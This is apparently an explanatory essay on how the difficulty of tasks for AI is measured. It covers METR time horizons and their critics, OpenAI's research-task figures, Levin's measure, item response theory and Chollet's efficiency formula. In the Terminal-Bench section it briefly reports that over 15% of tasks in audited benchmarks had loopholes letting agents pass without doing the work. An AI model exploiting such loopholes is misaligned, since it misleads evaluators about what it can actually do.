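In software and reasoning, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tests in which an agent operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing about as fast but were roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months, though METR had to measure it by a different method.

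A model could therefore have a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and about one minute in using a mouse. In the first OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, 75% of the failures its designers examined involved inaccurate clicks. People rarely think of clicking in the right place as part of a task's difficulty, and it adds almost nothing to the time they take. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people are paid to do.

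Several of the human times in this study were rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on some of the mathematics problems. For a harder contest with 15 questions and a 180-minute limit, he estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question, assuming that the longest would take five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of human demonstrations by 0.7236, because people had succeeded at only 72.36% of the tasks.

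For many tests, METR had only a model's published overall score, so it could not work out both the model's horizon and its slope, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the score. METR had enough detail to check this method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The true slope there was much steeper than 0.6, and the assumption had greatly exaggerated a strong model's horizon, because when success falls steeply with length, a high score means only that the model can do slightly longer problems.

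METR also left tests out of its main analysis if human time hardly predicted success on them, excluding any test on which more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6. This is reasonable for calculating horizons, because a horizon means little without a clear relationship between human time and success. But we can't then use the remaining fields as evidence that human time predicts difficulty in general.

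Questions about videos lack that relationship. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% for videos between 30 minutes and an hour long. METR extrapolated that the model would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR then looked at another test that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. The success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant part doubled in length, and the true effect could have been zero.

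A longer video usually doesn't require more steps of reasoning, and METR suspects that this is why video length matters so little. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, since a person can skip through an hour of film to find one scene. METR found no data on how long people took to answer the questions. The result therefore shows that the length of the material is a bad substitute for working time, but not whether working time itself would have predicted the models' results.

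Price did no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a test made from real freelance programming jobs. How much a job paid had no significant relationship with o1's success. METR found this surprising, because the jobs seemed similar to the software tasks on which the time people take predicts models' success well.

### A time horizon for chess computers

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a counterexample from chess. He argued that if someone had applied METR's analysis to chess in the early 1990s, computers would already have had time horizons of hours or days. Weaker players need longer than strong ones to find good moves, so we can express a computer's strength as the time a person would need to play equally well.

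Converting a chess rating into human time involves a lot of guesswork. Suppose a computer is 500 rating points stronger than a good amateur in games where each player has two hours. If every doubling of thinking time adds 100 points to the amateur's rating, the gap is five doublings, and the computer has a horizon of 64 hours. If a doubling adds 200 points, the horizon is about 11 hours. If it adds 50, the horizon is 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. These values are invented, but a realistic one would be hard to choose. In hippke's experiment, halving Stockfish's search lowered its rating by anywhere from 14 to 335 points. An amateur might also stop gaining from extra time well before reaching the computer's level, and then no amount of time would be enough.

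Multiplication is a simpler example. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers with the method people learn at school takes 10,000 times as many single-digit products as multiplying two ten-digit numbers. The average man with a pencil, who needed five minutes for the shorter problem, would need more than 800 hours for the longer one. A computer does it in a fraction of a second. METR would probably not count this as a long task, because people could split the single-digit products among themselves. A game of chess would be harder to exclude on these grounds, because each move depends on the ones before it.

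The chess example is a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of general ability, because a horizon only describes how a particular system does on a particular type of task. A computer with a chess horizon of several days couldn't do anything else, and a forecaster who took that horizon as a sign that machines would soon do several days of other work would have been badly wrong.

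The objection is weaker against METR's own claims. METR tests systems that can attempt many kinds of work, and acknowledges that their horizons vary enormously between fields. The July 2025 study also found rapid growth in mathematics, science questions and computer use as well as in software, mostly with general-purpose models. Chess computers, by contrast, improved for decades without getting better at any of these. By 2026 the best agents could complete most of the original OSWorld tasks, so computer use had caught up a good deal. But this doesn't show how much progress in software will carry over to management or nursing. These are two of the most common highly paid jobs in the United States, and METR says its tests mostly leave them out.

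### Objections to the tasks and the timing

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. He calls METR's tasks contrived. A program must be able to score them, which rules out most work that requires value judgements. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin acknowledges that METR had listed these differences from real work itself.

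To find out how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being unlike earlier problems or taking place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, with no sign that progress on messy tasks was levelling off. This evidence is useful, but it covers only tasks that a program can score. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of scoring it automatically.

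Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its researchers' peers. Other programmers might have taken much more or less time. When METR tested people on real problems from its own software, contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

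A task that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. If an employer's staff already know their jobs, an agent with a two-hour horizon may be able to replace only a quarter of an hour of their work at a time.

Kwa and colleagues argue that an error of this kind would hardly change their forecast. They write that even if all their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, in less than a decade agents would still be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which at one doubling every 207 days would delay reaching any given horizon by slightly less than two years.

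The argument holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. If contractors lose a few minutes on a short task but several days on a long one because they don't know the code, horizons will also appear to grow faster than they would with maintainers' times. METR could test this by timing both groups on tasks of many lengths, but that would be expensive.

Gregory Lewis raises a related difficulty in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post from August 2026. He argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Going from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour horizon may not be as large an improvement in ability as going from 100 hours to 200. A straight line on METR's chart means that horizons are growing exponentially, but it doesn't show that ability is too.

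### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, which made the models' horizons difficult to estimate. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

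METR can add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. If three people each attempted a month-long task, at about 167 hours per person, they would use about 500 hours, a fifth of the time METR originally spent on people's attempts at all its tasks. Some of them might also fail, and METR would then have no completion time to record for those attempts.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the original rate of one doubling every 207 days. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. But one of the three was METR's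 time horizon and another focused on mathematics, so this doesn't show that progress has sped up everywhere.

Models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. That same autumn, AI proved famous conjectures, some of which would have taken a mathematician years. A METR researcher may need far less time to design a useful test than a mathematician needs to prove a conjecture. If so, ranking the two tasks by human time would give the wrong order of difficulty for the machines of late 2026.

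### Time and type of task at OpenAI

OpenAI has published results from everyday work inside the company, where people choose tasks because they need them done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

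Longer tasks were harder in both months, as METR's curve predicts, but difficulty varied more by type of work than by length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% that involved starting it, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader groups between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

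OpenAI's summary gives the success rates for each type of task but not the hours each type takes people, so we can't tell from it whether the type of task matters more than its length. Checking on a training run may simply take people much less time than writing code.

If task length alone explained the drop from 79% to 25%, the coding tasks would have to take people about 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks. That drop is a fall of 2.42 in the log-odds of success, the quantity inside METR's curve, which equals four doublings of task length at a slope of 0.6. With the flatter slope of about 0.46 implied by OpenAI's own October figures, the coding tasks would have to take nearly 40 times as long. A difference of that size is possible if a typical check takes ten minutes and a typical piece of code takes several hours. The type of work probably matters, given what METR found in other fields,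 but we can't tell how much from these percentages.

The improvement between March and October has a similar problem. OpenAI cautioned that some of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). As researchers learn which tasks agents do well, they will assign more of them, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Researchers may also start assigning harder tasks, which would hide some of the real progress.

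In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an increase he made to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

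Some of this gap may come from whose time is being estimated. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, METR's times for newcomers could be 5 to 18 times as long for the same work. That would reduce the gap from 33 times to roughly two to seven times. The rest could come from messier tasks, or from Naam's estimates for METR's scale, which he did not measure but extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of general capability, assuming that five points equal one doubling of the horizon.

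Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which is more serious because a gap of constant size would only delay METR's forecasts. OpenAI's figures give this some support. If we treat its two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have nearly quadrupled over those seven months. These estimates are very rough, because each curve is drawn through only two points and the 80% figures require extending it far below two hours. But if they are about right, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

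## Measuring difficulty without reference to people

When difficulty is measured in working time, the result depends on who is timed. METR's contractors, for example, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same code. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring difficulty without reference to people. They look for the smallest and fastest program that can do a task, check which AI systems fail at it, or rate the separate abilities it requires.

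### How cost grows with size

Computational complexity theory, which dates from the 1960s, measures a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size, usually in the worst case. For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work.

For some problems, theorists have also proved a minimum that no method can beat. For example, a program that sorts 1,000 names by comparing them two at a time must find the right order among 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 possibilities, and no comparison is sure to rule out more than half of those that remain. The base-2 logarithm of that product is slightly over 8,529, so some lists will take at least 8,530 comparisons. This minimum applies even to comparison methods that nobody has invented, whereas other task-specific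 measures normally give a figure only after someone has found a good method.

Complexity theory is little help with a single chess position, because it deals with families of problems that can grow without limit, and a chessboard has 64 squares. Theorists have studied chess on boards of any size and proved that the time needed to work out who wins grows exponentially with the board in the worst case. But the ordinary board has a finite number of positions. A program could in principle store the best move for each one, and for a single position the best program just prints one move. The theory therefore treats the time needed to solve ordinary chess as a constant, however large. A forecaster in 1958 could not have used the theory to predict that a desktop computer of the 1990s would be fast enough to match Kasparov.

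Complexity theory is even less suited to tasks like finding a cat in a photograph. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat, so there is no exact problem to analyse. A photograph's size can be measured in pixels, but more pixels usually make the cat easier to find. Worst-case difficulty can also be misleading. Engineers routinely solve very large NP-complete problems when they check chip designs, because the cases they meet are far from the worst.

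### The smallest and fastest program

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, worked out a task's difficulty mathematically with a measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which gives every program a cost:

cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program takes)

The difficulty of a task is then the lowest cost of any program that does it well enough.

The logarithm comes from a blind search for a program, which tries every string of bits in turn. Reaching a program of L bits takes about 2^L tries. If each try runs for S steps, the whole search takes about 2^L × S steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ S. One extra bit of length therefore counts the same as doubling the running time.

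One way to play tic-tac-toe perfectly is to store the right move for every position. The game has 5,478 reachable positions, including the empty board and finished games. Four bits are enough to name one of nine squares, so the table takes 21,912 bits. Another way is to write a program that looks ahead to the end of every possible game. Its rules and search procedure might take 300 characters in a compact programming language, or 2,400 bits. From the empty board, it examines 549,946 positions. If we count one step for each position, the running time adds only 19 bits.

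| Way of playing | Length in bits | Logarithm of steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 21,912 | about 4 | about 21,900 |
| Search program | about 2,400 | about 19 | about 2,400 |

The table's figure is slightly too low because it leaves out the code that finds the right entry. The search program's figure is still about nine times lower.

Each total is only an upper limit on the difficulty of tic-tac-toe, since someone may find a program with a lower total. Treating rotations and mirror images as the same position would shrink the table to 765 entries, or 3,060 bits, plus some code for turning the board. That is close enough to the search program's total for the choice of programming language to determine which is lower. Changing the language alters every program's length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This hardly matters for a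 huge program, but the translator could easily be longer than the whole tic-tac-toe program.

Levin's measure, which doesn't require timing people, agrees with how computing developed. School multiplication needs perhaps 1,000 bits of program, plus seven for the 100 products of single digits it computes. The smallest version of YOLO26, which finds cats and many other objects in pictures, contains 2.4 million trained numbers, or 38 million bits at 16 bits each. Its 5.4 billion operations per picture add only 32 more. A much shorter program that finds only cats may exist, but with the best programs we have, finding cats scores tens of thousands of times higher than multiplication.

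Levin's measure gives running time little weight. Alpha-beta pruning cuts a twelve-turn chess search from 1.7 × 10^19 positions to 8.2 billion, but this saves only 31 bits, the length of about four characters of code. Pruning takes more than four characters to write, so the program without it would score better, even though it would need 2,700 years for a move on Deep Blue's hardware. Hernández-Orallo avoids such results by making a time limit part of the task, so a program that misses the limit is unacceptable, however short it is.

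He also requires a standard of success. His main example is a test that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, in which the subject sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. He describes programs that, instead of counting the dots, pick random points on each panel and choose the panel where fewer points land on a dot. They are right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with 10 and 86.8% with 100. Many animal studies accept 80% as success, so the 100-point program would pass. Going from 10 points to 100 adds only about 3.3 bits to the resources it needs. But the dots vary in size, and the darker panel sometimes has fewer of them, so a program that had to be right every time would need extra code to recognise and count dots.

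Rating a single question is harder than rating a task. Hernández-Orallo points out that 1252/626 looks harder than 6/3, but a program written for either one alone only has to print "2". He suggests rating a question by the least resource-intensive program that gets it right and is also the best choice for the whole task at some level of accuracy. For continuing a series of letters, a program that knows a few common patterns can handle "aaaaaaa" but not "aacaeag", so the second series is harder. Sanghi's program for IQ tests worked much like that program. According to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), Hernández-Orallo's test also used Levin's measure to set the difficulty of its sequences.

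A task's complexity can be measured without reference to people, but it may not indicate how hard the task is for a machine. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) studied small artificial worlds made of cells that change by fixed rules, and found no apparent correlation between how complex a world's behaviour was and how hard it was for a program to do well there. This matters for definitions of intelligence that weight tasks by the complexity of their surroundings, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence".

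### What the best program leaves out

Researchers can rarely find the true minimum. If only length counted, no general method could find the shortest program, because some candidates run forever and no general method can tell which. Counting steps as well removes this obstacle in principle. Once we have a program that scores 2,419, we can abandon any other that runs for more than 2^2,419 steps, but that is far too long to wait. For tasks with endless variety, such as translation, no amount of testing proves that a program will always do well enough, so Hernández-Orallo settles for a stated level of confidence. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) examined every program up to a certain size, but only in a tiny language and on artificial tasks.

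Allowing practice also complicates the definition. If a program can attempt a task any number of times and gets a score after each attempt, a short program can run through all possible programs, test each one and keep the best. No task would then be harder than writing that search. Hernández-Orallo fixes the number of attempts to prevent this, but the difficulty of some tasks then depends on the number he chooses.

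Levin's measure corresponds to the work of a searcher who knows nothing, so its largest omission is the work it actually takes to find a program. The tic-tac-toe program has a value of 2,419 on this measure, which means a blind search for it would take about 10^728 steps. A programming student can write one in an afternoon because she already knows the rules, a programming language and the idea of looking ahead. The measure doesn't account for this knowledge or the work other people did to discover it. It also omits the years before anyone thought of alpha-beta pruning and the annotators' labour behind the cat detectors.

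### Inferring difficulty from failures

Item response theory is much easier to apply, because it requires only a record of which systems got which questions right. It uses the same logistic curve as METR's time horizon, without the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the curves that best fit the recorded answers. Questions that only strong systems answer correctly get a high difficulty, and systems that answer them correctly get a high ability.

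The result depends on which systems take the test. Suppose ten programs face two questions, a ten-digit multiplication and a picture with a cat to find. Eight of the programs are calculators and two are cat detectors. Every program gets exactly one question right, so the fit gives them all the same ability, which we can call zero. Eight out of ten succeed at the multiplication, so with a slope of 1 its difficulty satisfies

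0.8 = 1 / (1 + e^b), which gives b = −1.39.

For the cat, the left side is 0.2 and the difficulty is +1.39. If we replace six of the calculators with cat detectors, the two difficulties swap, though neither question has changed.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo raised this objection when they wrote that there is no typical group of machines. The method works well in exams because the next thousand students will be much like the last thousand. Language models resemble one another more than calculators resemble cat detectors, so the method also works reasonably well for them, as long as new models have roughly the same strengths as the old ones.

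Epoch AI uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. It treats each benchmark as one question that gets a score rather than being marked right or wrong. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have been tested on several. In Epoch AI's data, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a practice mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Results like these raise FrontierMath's difficulty on the scale.

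*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that two fixed points set the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value such as 142 means nothing by itself, so Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts the index into an expected score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, reports that capability on this scale rose roughly linearly over time, although the calculation uses no dates.

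Rating single tasks takes more data than researchers usually have. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch AI's method to tasks from computer science research. It defines a task's difficulty as the capability at which an agent would pass it half the time. The median task's difficulty was about equal to the strongest agent's capability, so on about half the tasks that agent would be expected to fail more often than it passed. But the estimates used data from only thirteen agents, and each task's difficulty was so uncertain that the researchers did not rank tasks by it. The measurement also still depends on people, because it compares each agent's code with a human reference solution.

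Models can also fail because a test is badly made. Ivan Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), he says that judging a task by how hard it is for people is a reasonable starting point but often fails. Models can cross-check a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, while a text program with interactive menus can completely stall an agent. He thinks the best way to diagnose a task's difficulty is to try it on models, but he does not define difficulty by the result.

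His reasons are practical. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes task writers who start with a task that models can do and delete words from the instructions until the models fail. Agents fail other tasks because they wrote a dollar sign where the checker accepts only a plain number, and some tasks go from very hard to very easy when someone fixes a bug. Mistakes can also make a task look too easy. An audit of five public benchmarks found that more than 15% of tasks had loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work.

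### Whether the units mean anything

Even a perfect fit would not show how much harder one task is than another. Gregory Lewis's objection to METR's chart, that its units may not be equal in size, also applies to these scales. On Epoch AI's index, the logistic curve determines the size of a unit. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The second improvement counts as twice as large because of the shape of the chosen curve, and other S-shaped curves could fit the scores just as well.

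Lewis thinks the choice of curve is a fairly small problem, since it would barely change the overall picture. The benchmarks worry him more. Their designers want to tell current models apart, so they keep writing tests suited to those models. He estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and reasoning. Progress on the index also appeared to speed up in 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. The models may really have improved faster, or the new tests may have stretched the scale where those models were strong. Lewis thinks METR's chart could have the same flaw, because its short and long tasks come from separate collections, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

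Lewis uses METR's time-horizon estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute increase between these two versions would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

One reply is that item response theory does have meaningful units in a stricter form, where every question has the same slope. Each extra unit of ability then multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every question. Lewis accepts this, but answers that such a scale would measure success on benchmark questions. The relationship between that success and ability at mathematics or programming would still be unknown.

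Difficulty lies on the same scale as ability, so his argument applies to it too. We can still put tasks in order, which is enough to find out whether the tasks that are hardest for people are also the hardest for a particular group of models. But we can't use such a scale to say that one task is twice as hard as another. Other measures have definite units. A FLOP is always one operation, and each bit of Levin's measure doubles the length of a blind search. We can count FLOPs only for a finished method, though, and hardly anyone can calculate Levin's measure.

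### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to rate questions independently of which systems have answered them. They replaced the single difficulty score with 18 scales. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, spotting relevant information and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, one rates how unusual the question is, and one rates how much work it involves. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

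Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and every level has a written description and three examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from statements like "all A are B" might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

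GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases, three to a case, and then settled their larger disagreements in discussion. On an index where 0.7 is good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.83 among the researchers themselves before the discussion.

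To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level, using only questions that rate no higher on any other scale than on this one. They fit a logistic curve to these rates and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. If the test had contained many more copies of its level-5 questions, that percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3. Adding other models to the test would not change the ability either, whereas it would in item response theory.

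The researchers then checked whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these programs with ones that used the average meaning of the question's words, and with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text. Each score below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

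| What the predictor uses | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average meaning of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar material, where a forecaster needs them. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues add that six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them together.

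A score of 0.75 still leaves many mistakes, and the predictions were worse for the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the score was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. The researchers attribute this mainly to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the range of questions they used. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so the same questions would include even fewer that are hard enough. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and suggested a second set of descriptions to subdivide level 5 and above. The scales also cover only text, so they can't be used to assess a cat detector or a household robot.

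### People in the scales

These scales still depend partly on people. Zhou and colleagues wanted scales that people could understand, and took the abilities partly from psychologists' lists of human abilities. They also set the levels by how few people succeed. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. The levels on the knowledge scales roughly follow the stages of education from elementary school to graduate school. The scale for the amount of work is based on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, which is almost exactly METR's measure.

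Human performance is therefore a yardstick again, but a weaker one. People supply the units, while each model's own results determine how much a unit matters for that model. A 4 for logic and a 4 for understanding other minds are about equally rare among people, but a model may be much better at one than the other, and the predictor can learn this. Judging by human effort alone means assuming that the two are equally hard for the machine. That assumption failed for arithmetic and mazes in the puzzle study by Wang and colleagues. Separate scales for quantities and space might have captured the difference.

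The scales are less useful when a difficulty has no human counterpart, as with the language models that failed at very easy sums or the agents that couldn't close a moving pop-up window. If no scale describes what went wrong, a predictor given only the ratings can't distinguish such questions from ones that are easy for the model. One scale covers a case of this kind by rating how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised questions that are common on the internet. Researchers could add scales for other machine weaknesses, but they would first have to discover each one by looking at what machines fail at.

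### Capability and generality

A scale of difficulty can also help to distinguish a system that does many easy things from one that does a few hard things. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used this idea to split "general intelligence" into two quantities. They plot a system's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Its generality depends on how close the curve is to a sudden drop, because a perfectly general system would solve everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. They measure the departure from this ideal as a spread:

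spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

where H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, with each level of difficulty counting equally. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5, the average difficulty of what it solves is 2.5, and its spread is √(5 × (5 − 5)) = 0, so its generality is infinite. Another system solves half of the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of what it solves is 5, so its spread is √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. Both systems would have the same average score. The calculation doesn't involve any other system. An assistant that can do only simple things may come out as more general than a brilliant specialist.

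How general a system looks depends on how we measure difficulty. Suppose we give a calculator a test with only two tasks, multiplying ten-digit numbers and drawing a box around a cat in a picture. If we rate the tasks by how long they take people, the calculator succeeds at the five-minute multiplication but fails at the 7.4-second cat task, so it looks like an extreme specialist. If we rate them by running cost or by Levin's measure, multiplication is the easier task. The calculator then solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing above it, so it counts as perfectly general. We could expose this mistake by adding a task that has a short, fast program but that the calculator can't do, such as alphabetizing a list of names.

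## Measuring how efficiently a skill is learned

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that adding more tasks to a test is not enough to make it a measure of general ability, because developers can prepare a system for any task they know about in advance. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead.

### Buying skill

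Chollet pointed out that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. Deep Blue's engineers built in knowledge for chess, and Sanghi and Dowe did the same for IQ tests. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet imagined a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could play any video game well, but its skill at one game would not help it play another.

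He thought the AI systems of 2019 were closer to this table than their results suggested. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

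Chollet's argument also explains why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn many other things. We can infer general ability from skill in people because we know roughly how they acquire skills. A chess program's skill, however, may reflect the intelligence of its engineers.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

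Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is:

efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Like Levin's measure, his uses a program's length in bits, but it doesn't include running time.

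Priors are the share of that program that the system contains before it starts learning. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. If the system fails to absorb some information and has to receive it again, that information counts again, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program we would still lack if we had the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that gets every training example right. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. If a test point at −0.1 turns out to be true, this rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets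 it right, because it keeps information that was unnecessary for the training examples but is necessary for the test.

Two hypothetical learners face a task whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long. Each starts with 200 bits of it, and the training examples contain the other 800. The simplest program that fits the examples would supply only 400 of those 800 bits, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. The quick learner absorbs all 800 bits in one pass through the examples. The slow learner absorbs 200 bits per pass, so it needs four passes. These contain 800, 600, 400 and 200 bits that it doesn't yet have, or 2,000 bits in total. Both learn to do the task perfectly, so each has a skill of 1. The table compares them with a program whose developers wrote in the whole solution.

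| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Solution built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |

An ordinary test would give the same mark to the quick learner, the slow learner and the program with the built-in solution. Under Chollet's formula, the quick learner is more than twice as efficient as the slow one, and the program scores zero because it needed no learning to solve the task. A system also scores zero if it is trained on so many examples that the simplest program that fits them passes the test too.

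On this account, a task's difficulty depends on what the learner starts with and which examples it gets, so a task has no single difficulty for all machines. Multiplication has no generalisation difficulty for a calculator, which contains the whole method, but may have a lot for a child who has seen a few worked examples.

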